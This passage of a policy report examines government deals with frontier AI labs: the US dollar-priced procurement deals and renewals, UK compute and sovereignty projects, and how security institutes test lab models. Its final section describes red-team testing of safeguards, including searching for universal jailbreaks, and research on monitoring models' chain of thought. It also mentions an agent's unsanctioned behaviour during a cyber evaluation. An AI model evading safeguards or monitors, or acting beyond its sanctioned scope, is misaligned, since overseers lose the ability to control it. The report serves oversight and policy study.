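The dollar deals let agencies try the technology before a long procurement process and gave the companies a way to win customers. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, argued in a March 2026 paper that the true costs of such offers come later. She is more concerned about habit than about technical lock-in, where an agency's data or software works with only one supplier. Staff build up saved projects, instructions and routines around one assistant, which makes switching a nuisance. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she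 wrote. FedScoop adds that removing a tool may push staff towards unapproved ones, and cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals said they already used AI that their organisation had not approved.

Centre Law Group's *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* describes a formal protest against the deals by Ask Sage, a competing supplier. Ask Sage objected that very low first-year prices, with no clear prices after that, could reduce competition later, and that some of the services lacked the security authorisation that agencies with sensitive data need. Ask Sage had an obvious commercial interest, but Tillipman made the same point about later prices.

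### What happened at renewal

The three best-known deals were due to expire on 30 September 2026. OpenAI was the first to agree new terms. From 1 October until the end of 2028, agencies pay half the normal price for what they use, with no minimum order. The bill depends on how many tokens, fragments of text a few characters long, the model reads and writes. OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month and opened the offer to state, local and tribal governments, which extends it to about 23 million people, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*.

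Anthropic kept its promotional price for another month and then moved to metered use with a 40% discount, as Wilkinson reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Google extended its $0.47 offer in September and again in November, to 28 February 2027, as Will reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026). Agencies that want to avoid metered bills can still move to Gemini for a few months, which gives them some bargaining power. But they would face the same problem in March.

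The new terms are better for agencies than the worst predictions. The discounts are large, and with no minimum order, an agency can stop buying whenever it likes. But the discounts are percentages off a list price that the company sets, so what agencies pay will change if the company changes that price. Agencies will also find it harder to budget. Wilkinson cites the analyst firm Gartner, which says that vendors are not transparent about how they count and bill tokens, and Tracy Woo of Forrester, who warns that a few heavy users can run up much of the bill. In the worked example above, licences cost a fixed £1.5 million. With metered pricing, that cost would grow with use, so the employees who get the most out of the tool may also be the most expensive. GSA now advises agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption regularly.

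The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the best example so far of how dependence develops. FedScoop reported that HHS gave all its staff Claude in December 2025, two months after giving them ChatGPT. Its deputy secretary encouraged them to "ask both and compare the responses". Having two suppliers is a sensible protection against lock-in. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic during a dispute over military use of its models. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed HHS among the civilian users that would have to unwind their projects. The General Services Administration (GSA) removed Anthropic from its shared AI platform and its main purchasing schedule, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

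The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) switched off Claude for its staff in March. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* quotes an employee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, as saying that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". The FDA began moving its internal chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Google's Gemini.

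By October HHS was using Claude again and planned to keep it by buying it without a competition. *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026) quotes the official notice: "the requirement is continuity of the existing Claude deployment". The department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summarising. Those are ordinary chatbot functions, and HHS had given its whole workforce another chatbot a year earlier. Tillipman told Alder that the notice looked like an admission of dependence, and that avoiding the trouble of switching does not normally justify skipping competition. The department did, however, describe the award as a limited stopgap until it could hold a competition for several suppliers.

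HHS was evidently able to leave Claude when the president ordered it to, though the move caused its staff some difficulty. It was much less willing to leave when a cheap deal was running out, which is when a government needs to be able to bargain. An agency is in a stronger position if it gets written commitments on later prices and on help with moving its data before its staff start using the product.

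### What a partnership adds to a purchase

Much of this evidence is about software that a government could have bought without any partnership. The Copilot trial ended six weeks before Britain signed its first memorandum with a frontier lab, and Microsoft took part as a supplier. GOV.UK Chat runs on Claude, but GDS gets the model through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. The team says it tested a range of models, including open-source ones, and chose based on accuracy, provided the response time was acceptable. It would presumably have made the same choice without a partnership with Anthropic.

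The clearest benefit of the American deals was a lower price. An agency negotiating alone would have been very unlikely to get ChatGPT for a dollar. For agencies that would otherwise have waited, the discount brought access, and perhaps use, forward by about a year. But a lower price doesn't make the software save more time, and the worked example suggests that licence fees seldom prevented departments from becoming more productive.

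Engineers' time could matter more. The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs* reports that Anthropic's engineers are working alongside British officials on the jobseekers' assistant, with the aim that the government can eventually run it alone. This helps with the weak step, redesigning the service around the model, because the engineers know what the model can do. If officials do learn to run the system, they would also depend less on the supplier. Large private customers can often buy similar help, so the partnership should be compared with a good commercial contract. DSIT could do this during the phased launch by giving some job centres the assistant with Anthropic's engineers on hand, and others a tool that officials had built on a model bought in the ordinary way. It could then count how many people found work and how many hours of advisers' time it took.

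## Do the partnerships give a country compute and control?

Governments also sign these agreements to get computing power at home and some control over the AI they rely on. In their 2025 memorandum, DSIT and OpenAI presented their partnership as a step towards "sovereign AI in the UK". They explained this as Britain continuing to drive critical research and taking an active part in developing the technology, neither of which requires a country to control any chips.

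Governments mean different things by "AI sovereignty". In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) found the term used for national language models, chip factories and rules about where companies store data. To see what a particular deal gives a country, it helps to split an AI service into layers and ask who could switch off each one.

### Who can switch off each layer

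*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) defines three levels of control over hardware: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. It applies them to nine leading cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres) had AI chips, and that these 132 were in only 33 countries.

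Only the US, China and a handful of European countries host data centres run by a large domestic company. This count leaves out smaller local providers, so it probably understates the compute some countries have. But those European countries have less control over the chips, because most are Nvidia's and the vast majority are made in Taiwan.

To keep a service running, a government also needs electricity, a model, data and people who can operate the system. The table covers these layers too, for a typical deal, in which an American lab runs its models in a data centre in an allied country.

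| Layer | Who could switch it off | What the host country controls |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | The host's planners and grid operator | Nearly everything |
| Data centre | Its owner, or a main tenant that leaves | The building is under local law, but the host can't make a tenant stay |
| Chips | The US government, by blocking exports; the maker, by ending support | Chips already installed, but not the next generation |
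| Cloud operator | The operating company or its home government | Little, unless a local company is the operator |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The lab | Nothing, because the lab keeps them |
| Data | Anyone who holds the only copy or the encryption keys | Depends on the contract and the operator's home law |
| Skills | Staff and employers who leave | Whatever local people have learned to do themselves |

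A foreign lab's data centre therefore gives its host the first layer, parts of several others and none of the model. The layers also differ in how quickly a country can lose them. US export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, but a country that already has its chips can keep using them for years. Access to a model can end in a day. Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox* reports that in 2026 a US export-control order made Anthropic switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide. Users would have lost access even if the models had been running in a data centre in their own country.

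### Foreign law follows the operator

According to Koopman, the British government used the October Budget to announce a data centre deal intended to keep the country's AI data in the UK. Storing data in the UK brings it under British law, but other countries' laws can still apply to it.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that a state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own citizens and companies wherever they operate. The US and China have both used the second kind of authority to pass laws, including the American CLOUD Act, that make their companies comply with government requests for data, even when the data is stored abroad. A data centre in Essex run by an American company is therefore subject to both the British and American governments, and which one prevails depends on treaties, enforcement and how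 far the company cooperates.

Richardson and colleagues estimated how common this overlap is, using a list of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the US. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their total value, and 56% of the value of projects described as being for AI. Companies from the host country operated 11% of the total value. The researchers used investment as a rough proxy for computing capacity. They could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, and American companies operated about three-quarters of the rest. The true American share is probably lower than three-quarters, because small local operators are easier to miss than large companies such as Microsoft.

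American cloud companies have responded with "sovereign" products, which Meinhardt and colleagues sort into three tiers.

In the first tier, the American company still runs everything but adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud so that Microsoft can't read their stored files. This protects against requests for data but doesn't help keep the service running. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which suggests that such an order could reach them.

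In the second tier, a local company operates the cloud with American technology. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and a venture of French telecoms and IT firms called Bleu uses Microsoft's. A foreign court would find it much harder to get data from either company. But both still depend on an American company for the underlying software, and presumably for new features and security fixes.

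The third tier is a cloud with no connection to the provider's global network, and sometimes none to the internet. Britain's intelligence agencies use one from Amazon. This tier gives the best protection against a sudden cut-off, although Meinhardt and colleagues point to doubts about how isolated such systems are.

The European Union is considering how much of this protection to require by law. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* describes the sovereignty levels in the EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act as a "price list". Stricter levels would shield sensitive work from American and Chinese law, but would cost more and leave users with less capable tools for a while. International Center for Law & Economics' *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) argues against excluding providers by nationality, and says Europe would gain more from faster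 permits, a bigger grid and more power. The two positions are compatible if only a small share of government work needs the strict levels, which might include a court's case files but wouldn't include a chatbot that explains how to renew a passport.

### What Britain has announced and built

Britain's main programme for building AI capacity, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, has fifty actions. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress report, published a year later, lists 38 of them as met. But an action can be met when the government designates a site or sets up a fund, so the count doesn't measure how much anyone has built.

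AI Growth Zones are the part most closely connected to the labs. By January 2026 the government had designated five, in Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, the North East of England and Lanarkshire in Scotland. It credited them with £28.2 billion in investment and more than 15,000 jobs, but said they still had to move "from designation to delivery". In August the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) announced that the computer maker Dell would set up a Scottish base and that the zone would support more than 3,400 jobs.

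When ministers announced the North East zone in September 2025, they said it could attract up to £20 billion. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption later asked DSIT under freedom of information law what the figure meant. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that DSIT called it an estimate of the further investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. Nobody had committed the money. Ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the announcement, and no more were planned. EuropeanPowell is a blogger who advised on the group's report, so is not a neutral source, but the explanation of the £20 billion came from DSIT. If the £28.2 billion includes that figure in full, about 70% of it is an estimate of the investment needed.

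Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* also found that the government had held no national public consultation on the zones, and that 84% of ministers' stakeholder meetings about data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. It called for a pause on new zones and AI data centres. Twelve days later the growth minister said construction would continue and described data centres as "essential infrastructure", according to *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026).

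Public computing has produced more results. The AI Research Resource gives researchers, businesses and start-ups free time on state-funded machines. The government took the largest step so far in July 2025, when it launched the Isambard-AI supercomputer at Bristol. In a summary published with the progress report, the UK government said that national AI capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs between 2024 and 2025, and set a target of 420 for 2030. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second. To reach the target, capacity has to grow by about 80% a year for five years.

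The next steps are at different stages:

- **Cambridge:** in January 2026 the government said it would multiply the university's supercomputing capacity by six by that spring.
- **Edinburgh:** the government recommitted £750 million to a national supercomputer there in June 2025, as Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with 750m funding pledge* reported. By September 2026 the building was nearly complete, according to O'Sullivan (2026), in *Structural beam of new national supercomputer signed by Britain's AI minister*.
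- **A national AI supercomputer for 2030:** the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* announced £750 million for this in June 2026, as part of a £1.1 billion hardware plan. Anyone adding up British spending should check whether this is the Edinburgh money again, because the amounts are identical.

The government will spend £400 million on chips for the 2030 machine and, unusually, has promised £150 million of that in advance for new designs from start-ups and British firms. A young chip company can show such a promise to investors before it has a product. ITPro's *UK’s AI Hardware Plan welcomed by industry* says the machine will mix proven and new processors, so the whole system won't fail if a new design does. The plan addresses the layer where Britain depends most on others, although a British-designed chip would probably still be made in Taiwan.

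The Sovereign AI Unit invests in British companies and has up to £500 million. One of its first investments was in OpenBind, a scientific dataset for discovering drugs. HM Treasury added £60 million in October 2026, and the UK government launched contests to buy research from start-ups, according to its *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. Demand for computing time far exceeds what the unit can easily provide. In the three months after it began offering time on the AI Research Resource, it received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is equivalent to about 7,600 GPUs running continuously for a year.

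### Two tenants leave

Stargate UK would have supplied roughly that many chips. In September 2025, OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced 8,000 GPUs for sites in north-east England, with room to grow to 31,000, as The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reported. The sites were in the North East AI Growth Zone, around North Tyneside and Blyth, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026 and gave no date for restarting it.

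OpenAI's objection to British regulation was mainly about copyright. It also complained about energy costs, though the government had already promised discounts for growth zones in the North East and Scotland. Another possible reason, according to Bloomberg Government, is that OpenAI was cutting back ambitious spending plans before listing its shares. Both explanations may be true. Britain could act on energy prices and copyright, but it had no influence over OpenAI's finances.

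In October Microsoft withdrew from a different project, Nscale's planned data centre in Loughton, Essex, where it had agreed to lease capacity, as Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026) reported. Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026) puts the planned number of chips at 23,040. In April, Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* noted that the site was still in early construction, although Nscale had originally expected to open it by 2026. The grid connection has since been delayed to the 2030s. Nscale says it remains committed to the £2 billion project, according to Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026).

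The next table compares these projects with Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati chip counts assume that each chip needs two kilowatts, including power for cooling and networking. The figure for British public machines assumes four petaFLOPs (thousandths of an exaFLOP) per chip, roughly what Nvidia's 2024 generation achieves with the low-precision arithmetic common in AI.

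| Project | AI chips | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK public AI compute, 2025 | About 5,000 (estimate) | Running |
| Stargate UK, first phase | 8,000 | Paused |
| Stargate UK, full plan | 31,000 | Paused |
| Loughton | 23,040 | No Microsoft; grid power in the 2030s |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | About 100,000 (estimate) | Due in 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, full site | About 500,000 (estimate) | Planned |

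If every British project in the table had gone ahead in full, the total would have been about 59,000 chips, well short of the first phase in Abu Dhabi. The government's 420-exaFLOP target for 2030 would take about 105,000 chips of the 2024 generation, or fewer of a newer one. Britain could do a lot of science with that, but it could not keep up with the frontier labs in training models. The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* quoted Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, making the same point in January: "We shouldn't try to outrun the US or China".

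Both British projects depended on a tenant, and a tenant can leave much more cheaply than an owner. An owner that has spent billions on a site will put up with a lot before abandoning it, which gives the host government some bargaining power. The government has less power over a company that has only agreed to rent chips from someone else, or to explore renting them, because that company loses little by leaving. Governments that want the benefits of hosting should therefore ask who will own the site and whether the lab must pay for a minimum amount of capacity even if it doesn't use it.

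### The Emirates, Norway and India

The United Arab Emirates has gone further than any other country in partnering with a foreign lab. It is using its land, energy and capital to host American technology. *Sorting for Sovereignty*, a commentary on national AI strategies, describes the Emirati and Saudi projects as gigawatt-scale construction that runs largely on American chips and models. If the Abu Dhabi site reaches its full gigawatt, the country will host one of the largest AI sites in the world. But the US government can still block shipments of new chips, and OpenAI will still hold the model weights. Meinhardt and colleagues expect Stargate sites to serve only OpenAI's models, so the host country may not be able to run any other models there.

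OpenAI was to be the first customer of a new data centre in Norway, but by mid-2026 it had begun to distance itself from the project, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. They report the same of flagship projects in Britain and the US, which suggests that Britain's electricity prices are only part of the explanation. A finished data centre would at least stay in Norway, and its owners could rent it to another customer.

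India has put more effort into the model, data and skills layers. Under its IndiaAI Mission, the state subsidises tens of thousands of GPUs and selects start-ups to build domestic models. The Indian developer Sarvam has trained models mainly on Indian data and sells voice assistants and other products that use them. Sarvam promises to keep recordings of what people say to these assistants on Indian servers under Indian law. India still needs foreign chips, though, and Meinhardt and colleagues think most countries cannot feasibly build a frontier model at home. Sarvam's customers get a system that no foreign lab can withdraw, but they will probably also want a foreign system for the hardest tasks.

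The Emirates may end up with far more computing power than India, but India would have more left if the American labs cut both countries off. A government would prefer the Emirati deal if it worried more about falling behind economically than about sanctions, and India's approach otherwise.

### Capability or dependence

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* supports partnership, arguing that no country is self-sufficient in AI and that a country that fails to adopt it will lose competitiveness and eventually some of its sovereignty. On this view, a government gains more from using the best models widely than from owning a second-rate one. Partnerships can also bring jobs, give local people experience with advanced systems and provide earlier access to new models. Meinhardt and colleagues found that some of these schemes have given local developers their first real access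 to AI chips, after years "at the back of the line".

Their main conclusion, however, is that many of the schemes promise countries ownership while deepening their reliance on American companies. OpenAI sells access to its models but doesn't let partner countries inspect or change them. Software written for Nvidia's chips is expensive to move to a competitor's. Countries that lack money may offer something else in exchange, as Iceland did with high-quality data in its own language. And because the strongest competitors are also American, changing supplier doesn't remove the political risk.

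The cases support some of the claimed benefits better than others. Jobs are the easiest benefit to announce, but many data centre jobs are in construction and end when the centre opens. The skills people gain depend on the work they do, and scientists who train models on Isambard-AI learn things that people who maintain a lab's cooling system don't. Early access to models doesn't seem to require a data centre, since AISI was testing OpenAI's models before the Stargate UK announcement and continued after the pause.

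Britain has not suffered much from dependence on Stargate UK either, because the project never got far enough for anyone to depend on it. It did lose time, because officials and local authorities had planned around the project, and start-ups that needed chips still had to look elsewhere. The case for worrying about dependence is stronger for cloud services and models, which departments already use every day. In HM Treasury's October package, Narayan said that Britain must not rely entirely on technology built overseas, yet the biosecurity laboratory in the same announcement is to run partly on credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

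Power supply was a problem for both British projects, and it is the layer that a host country controls most fully. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that electricity, cooling and network connections are the limits on a country's AI, and that plans covering only data or software assume these are unlimited. No agreement with a lab can make up for a grid connection that arrives in the 2030s. Fixing the grid would make Britain more attractive to foreign labs and give it more power for its own machines, so it doesn't have to settle the argument about dependence first.

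Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government maps what it depends on at each layer, spreads its purchases among several suppliers and insists on technical standards that let it switch between them. Spreading purchases works well for chatbots and cloud storage, but less well for AI chips, where one company dominates, or against a US government decision that affects every American supplier at once.

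### Running open-weight models

A government can control the model layer by using open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Once a government has the files on its own machines, the developer can't withdraw them or see what officials type. The developer's nationality also matters less, because a law that makes a company hand over data has little effect if the company never receives any. A model can still have hidden flaws or political biases from its training, so somebody has to test it.

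The best open-weight models are generally weaker than the best closed ones, and a developer may decide not to publish the next version. A government that runs an open-weight model itself also has to supply the chips and engineers. When the Government Digital Service chose Claude over open-source models for GOV.UK Chat, it gave up some control to get better answers, which was reasonable for a public service.

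The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a country needs only enough computing power of its own to make its dependence on foreign models reversible, which is a small amount. The government would normally use the best foreign models but keep an open-weight model ready in case it lost access to them.

A rough calculation suggests the reserve could be small. If half a million officials each sent a model 20 requests in an eight-hour day, and each answer were 1,000 tokens long (around 750 words), the model would have to produce 10 billion tokens a day, or about 350,000 a second. If one chip can generate 1,000 tokens a second when serving many users at once, the whole civil service would need about 350 chips, or 700 to allow for busy periods. Those 700 chips are about a seventh of the public computing power Britain had in 2025. Researchers would lose that computing time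 during an emergency, but the country could keep its officials' assistants running without a project on the scale of Stargate.

The reserve would have to be much larger if officials used AI agents, which may work for hours on a single task. If they used a hundred times as many tokens, it would need about 35,000 chips before allowing for busy periods, more than the full plan for Stargate UK. A government's fallback will therefore cost more as it hands more work to agents. A fallback is also less useful for cyber defence than for office work, because a weaker model may miss flaws that an attacker with a newer model can find.

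## How does information pass from a lab to a security institute?

A government that wants to defend its hospitals and power stations against attackers who use the newest models needs to know what those models can do, preferably before they are released. To learn this, AISI and CAISI depend on what each lab agrees to share, which can range from a report the lab is publishing anyway to records of how its staff use an unreleased model.

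### What a lab can share

The table lists the main kinds of information, roughly from the least revealing to the most.

| What the lab shares | What the institute can find out | What the lab risks |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Which tests the lab ran and what it concluded | Very little, because the lab chose the contents |
| Ordinary access to the model | What any customer could get the model to do | News of an unreleased product getting out |
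| Versions with reduced safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | A stolen login that gives an outsider an unprotected model |
| Reasoning records | How a model, or the system watching it, reached a decision | Competitors copying the model by training on the records |
| Details of safeguard design | Where the defences are likely to be weak | A leak that tells attackers where to aim |
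| Internal test results | What the lab found but did not publish | Bad publicity and legal liability |
| Forecasts of coming capability | What to prepare for, and by when | Competitors learning its plans |
| Incident reports, including near misses | How protections fail in real use | Bad publicity and lawsuits |
| Data on internal deployment | How much of the lab's research AI does, and who checks it | Exposure of research methods, and attention from regulators |

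Published reports are the easiest to get, but they can come too late. Labs describe a new model's tests and known risks in a system card, usually published on the day of release. Pistillo and Stix (2024) note in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that OpenAI released GPT-4o in mid-May 2024 but did not publish its system card until 8 August. People therefore used the model for about twelve weeks before they could read the company's account of its risks.

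An institute learns most from model access when it has versions of the model with and without safeguards. The version without safeguards shows what the model can do, and comparing the two shows how much the safeguards achieve.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and records of these steps are useful to testers. In 2025 OpenAI let AISI read the chains of thought of the models that monitor its products for dangerous requests, so testers could see why a monitor had let something through. OpenAI did not list any reasoning records from the models that answer users. An institute would need those records to learn whether such a model was hiding something.

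Internal test results and incident reports carry a legal risk. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that if the law makes developers disclose their safety tests, some may test less rigorously to avoid having bad results to report. They also want labs to report near misses, which existing public databases of AI incidents leave out because they record only actual harm.

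### A test from start to finish

The fullest public account of a test is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which covers AISI's work on the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day, adds some of the steps. Both companies were describing partnerships they were proud of, so their accounts probably show the process at its best. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the main point, that both companies gave it tools and safeguard details that are not public.

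First, the lab has to tell the institute that something is ready to test. AISI began work on OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025, about two months before ChatGPT Agent came out and three months before GPT-5. This work was not tied to one launch, so AISI did not necessarily have GPT-5 for those three months. Other outside evaluators have had from no time to more than 20 working days before a release. Executive Order 14409 has since introduced a 30-day window in the US for the models it covers.

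The lab then sets up access. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It switched off certain defences so that testers could examine the others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts, which could have locked the testers out. Anthropic gave both institutes a range of models, from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with documents on its safeguard design and known weaknesses. Testers could also see live scores from its classifiers, the programs that check whether a request or answer is harmful.

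Neither company mentioned giving an institute its model weights. Without the weights, testers can't build their own version of a model and have to ask the lab for each configuration. OpenAI made several for AISI on request as test results came in, but a less willing lab could delay a test by responding slowly.

Next, the institute needs somewhere safe to run the tests. A model that is trying to break into computers should be able to reach only practice systems, and a test that draws on weapons secrets needs vetted staff and classified machines. UK AISI has had trouble with this step, and published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cyber evaluation. On 1 October 2026 it described recent security changes to its frontier evaluations and the work that remained. A lab that hands over its most capable model therefore relies on the institute to build secure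 test systems as well as to keep what it learns confidential.

Testing happens in rounds. With Anthropic's models, testers first developed attacks on an unprotected version, then refined them against increasingly strong defences. They mainly looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards on almost any request. OpenAI's and AISI's teams met about once a week. Anthropic communicated with the institutes daily during critical phases.

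Real attackers lack this privileged access. They can't read a monitor's reasoning or switch off account bans, and OpenAI says AISI found some failures that would have been much harder for outsiders to find. A successful attack in such a test proves that a weakness exists, but it gives little indication of how soon a criminal would discover it.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed some of the vulnerabilities in the product, responded to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and retrained classifiers that had missed something. AISI then attacked the improved system, and the process repeated. How long a fix takes depends on the problem. CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the product was built. After the July 2025 release, it attacked the product and reported two flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. Anthropic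 restructured its whole safeguard design after one finding, which must have taken much longer.

Much less is public about what the institutes then tell ministers. UK AISI planned from the start to set up channels to policymakers, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, but neither company's account covers this step. In the US the route is changing, with three senior CAISI officials to report to the White House under a plan relayed by Reuters. The administration finalised a set of voluntary cyber tests in August 2026, but an official did not immediately explain how the results would be reported (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The route may not matter much for a flaw in a safeguard, because the lab can fix it without any minister knowing. But if a test shows that a model can attack power stations, somebody in government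 has to hear about it in time to warn their operators.

techUK (2024), the trade association for British technology companies, explained that AISI would publish only selected findings, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security material. AISI would also keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, since a lab that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass. AISI also publishes general trends, which show how models are changing as a group without revealing everything it told a particular lab about its own. Its Frontier AI Trends Report draws on two years of tests, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

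### CAISI's agreements with the labs

The American testing agreements date from 29 August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and each company would also research together how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

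The Trump administration kept the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but renegotiated them. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that the two earlier partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. CAISI therefore had testing agreements with at least five developers.

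The two announcements describe much the same work but give different reasons for it. In 2024 NIST said the evaluations would build on President Biden's executive order and companies' voluntary commitments to his administration. In 2026 it cited the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. The 2026 announcement did not mention Britain, but the agreements, whose text is not public, may still include cooperation with AISI. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a news article on the May announcement, noted that the administration had not disclosed the details, or what controls it might impose in response to test results.

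CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, or about two a month if the count starts with the August 2024 agreements, which is a lot for such a small organisation. But NIST did not break the figure down by company or say how many of the evaluations took place before release. An evaluation could be a few days of standard questions or months of attacks on a product's safeguards, so the total is a poor guide to how closely CAISI examined any one model.

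CAISI gets help from other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The taskforce began in November 2024 with members from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. These members included the National Security Agency, the homeland security department's cyber security agency and ten energy department laboratories.

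By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce. They develop tests, assess risks jointly and probe models for weaknesses in fields such as nuclear, chemical and biological security. Under the May agreements, evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests, and they give regular feedback through the taskforce.

A standards agency needs these partners because it doesn't hold the relevant secrets. For instance, to judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon is correct, a tester has to know the correct answer, which is classified. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* makes the same argument for a state testing body, saying that only governments can run national security evaluations because these require very sensitive knowledge.

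The classified testing in the May agreements lets specialists use real secrets in their questions, but the lab may learn less from the results. An engineer without a security clearance can't read a classified finding, so CAISI may only be able to tell the lab that a model failed, not exactly how. The lab would then have to fix the problem from a general description.

### AISI's research agreement with Google DeepMind

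AISI had been testing Google DeepMind's models for two years when the two organisations signed a research memorandum in December 2025. The memorandum is a separate document within the government's broader partnership with the company. In a test, the lab supplies a model and the institute looks for problems. Under the memorandum, staff from both organisations research questions together and publish their findings. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company will share proprietary models, data and ideas.

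One subject is how to monitor a model's chain of thought. If a model writes out a plan to do something harmful, a person or another program may catch the plan before the model acts. This works only as long as the written steps reflect what the model is really doing. AISI can study this better with the developer's help, because the question involves how the company trains its models as well as what the models write.

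The partners will also study the economic effects of AI. They plan to simulate real work tasks, have experts score and check them, and sort them by features such as complexity. They aim to help predict how AI will affect jobs over the long term. A government could use such predictions to plan training and benefits, though a model that does well on a simulated task may still not be much use in an office.

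Isaac and Larter name another subject, the possibility that a model follows its instructions and still harms a user's emotional wellbeing. UK AISI's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, mentions only the other two as initial areas. The difference may be one of emphasis. Neither announcement gives a budget, staff numbers or a date for the first results. This agreement will still be easier to check than most testing agreements, because anyone will be able to see whether the joint papers appear.

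### Keeping the information confidential

Freedom of information law applies to AISI and CAISI because both are public bodies, but its exemptions cover much of what labs give them. Without those exemptions, competitors and journalists could obtain the information by requesting it, and labs would share far less.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets a department withhold trade secrets and material that would harm a company's commercial interests, unless the public interest favours release. Material that a company supplied in confidence has stronger protection, and the department can withhold it if releasing it would give the company grounds to sue. The Act also has an exemption for national security. The American Freedom of Information Act exempts classified material, trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals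 a company's secrets without legal authority commits a crime.

A lab therefore has good reason to put confidentiality terms in writing before it sends anything. Some information about a partnership can still become public despite these exemptions, as it did when DSIT answered the request about trials with OpenAI.

Legal protection doesn't stop a spy or a careless employee from leaking information. Pistillo and Stix, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend that institutes tighten security as a model gets closer to a dangerous capability. Ordinary confidentiality might be enough for information about early signs of the capability. For later signs, the institute could mark the information as "controlled" or classify it, and key staff would need security clearance. A leak could show hostile states what to try and push other labs to hurry and cut corners on safety.

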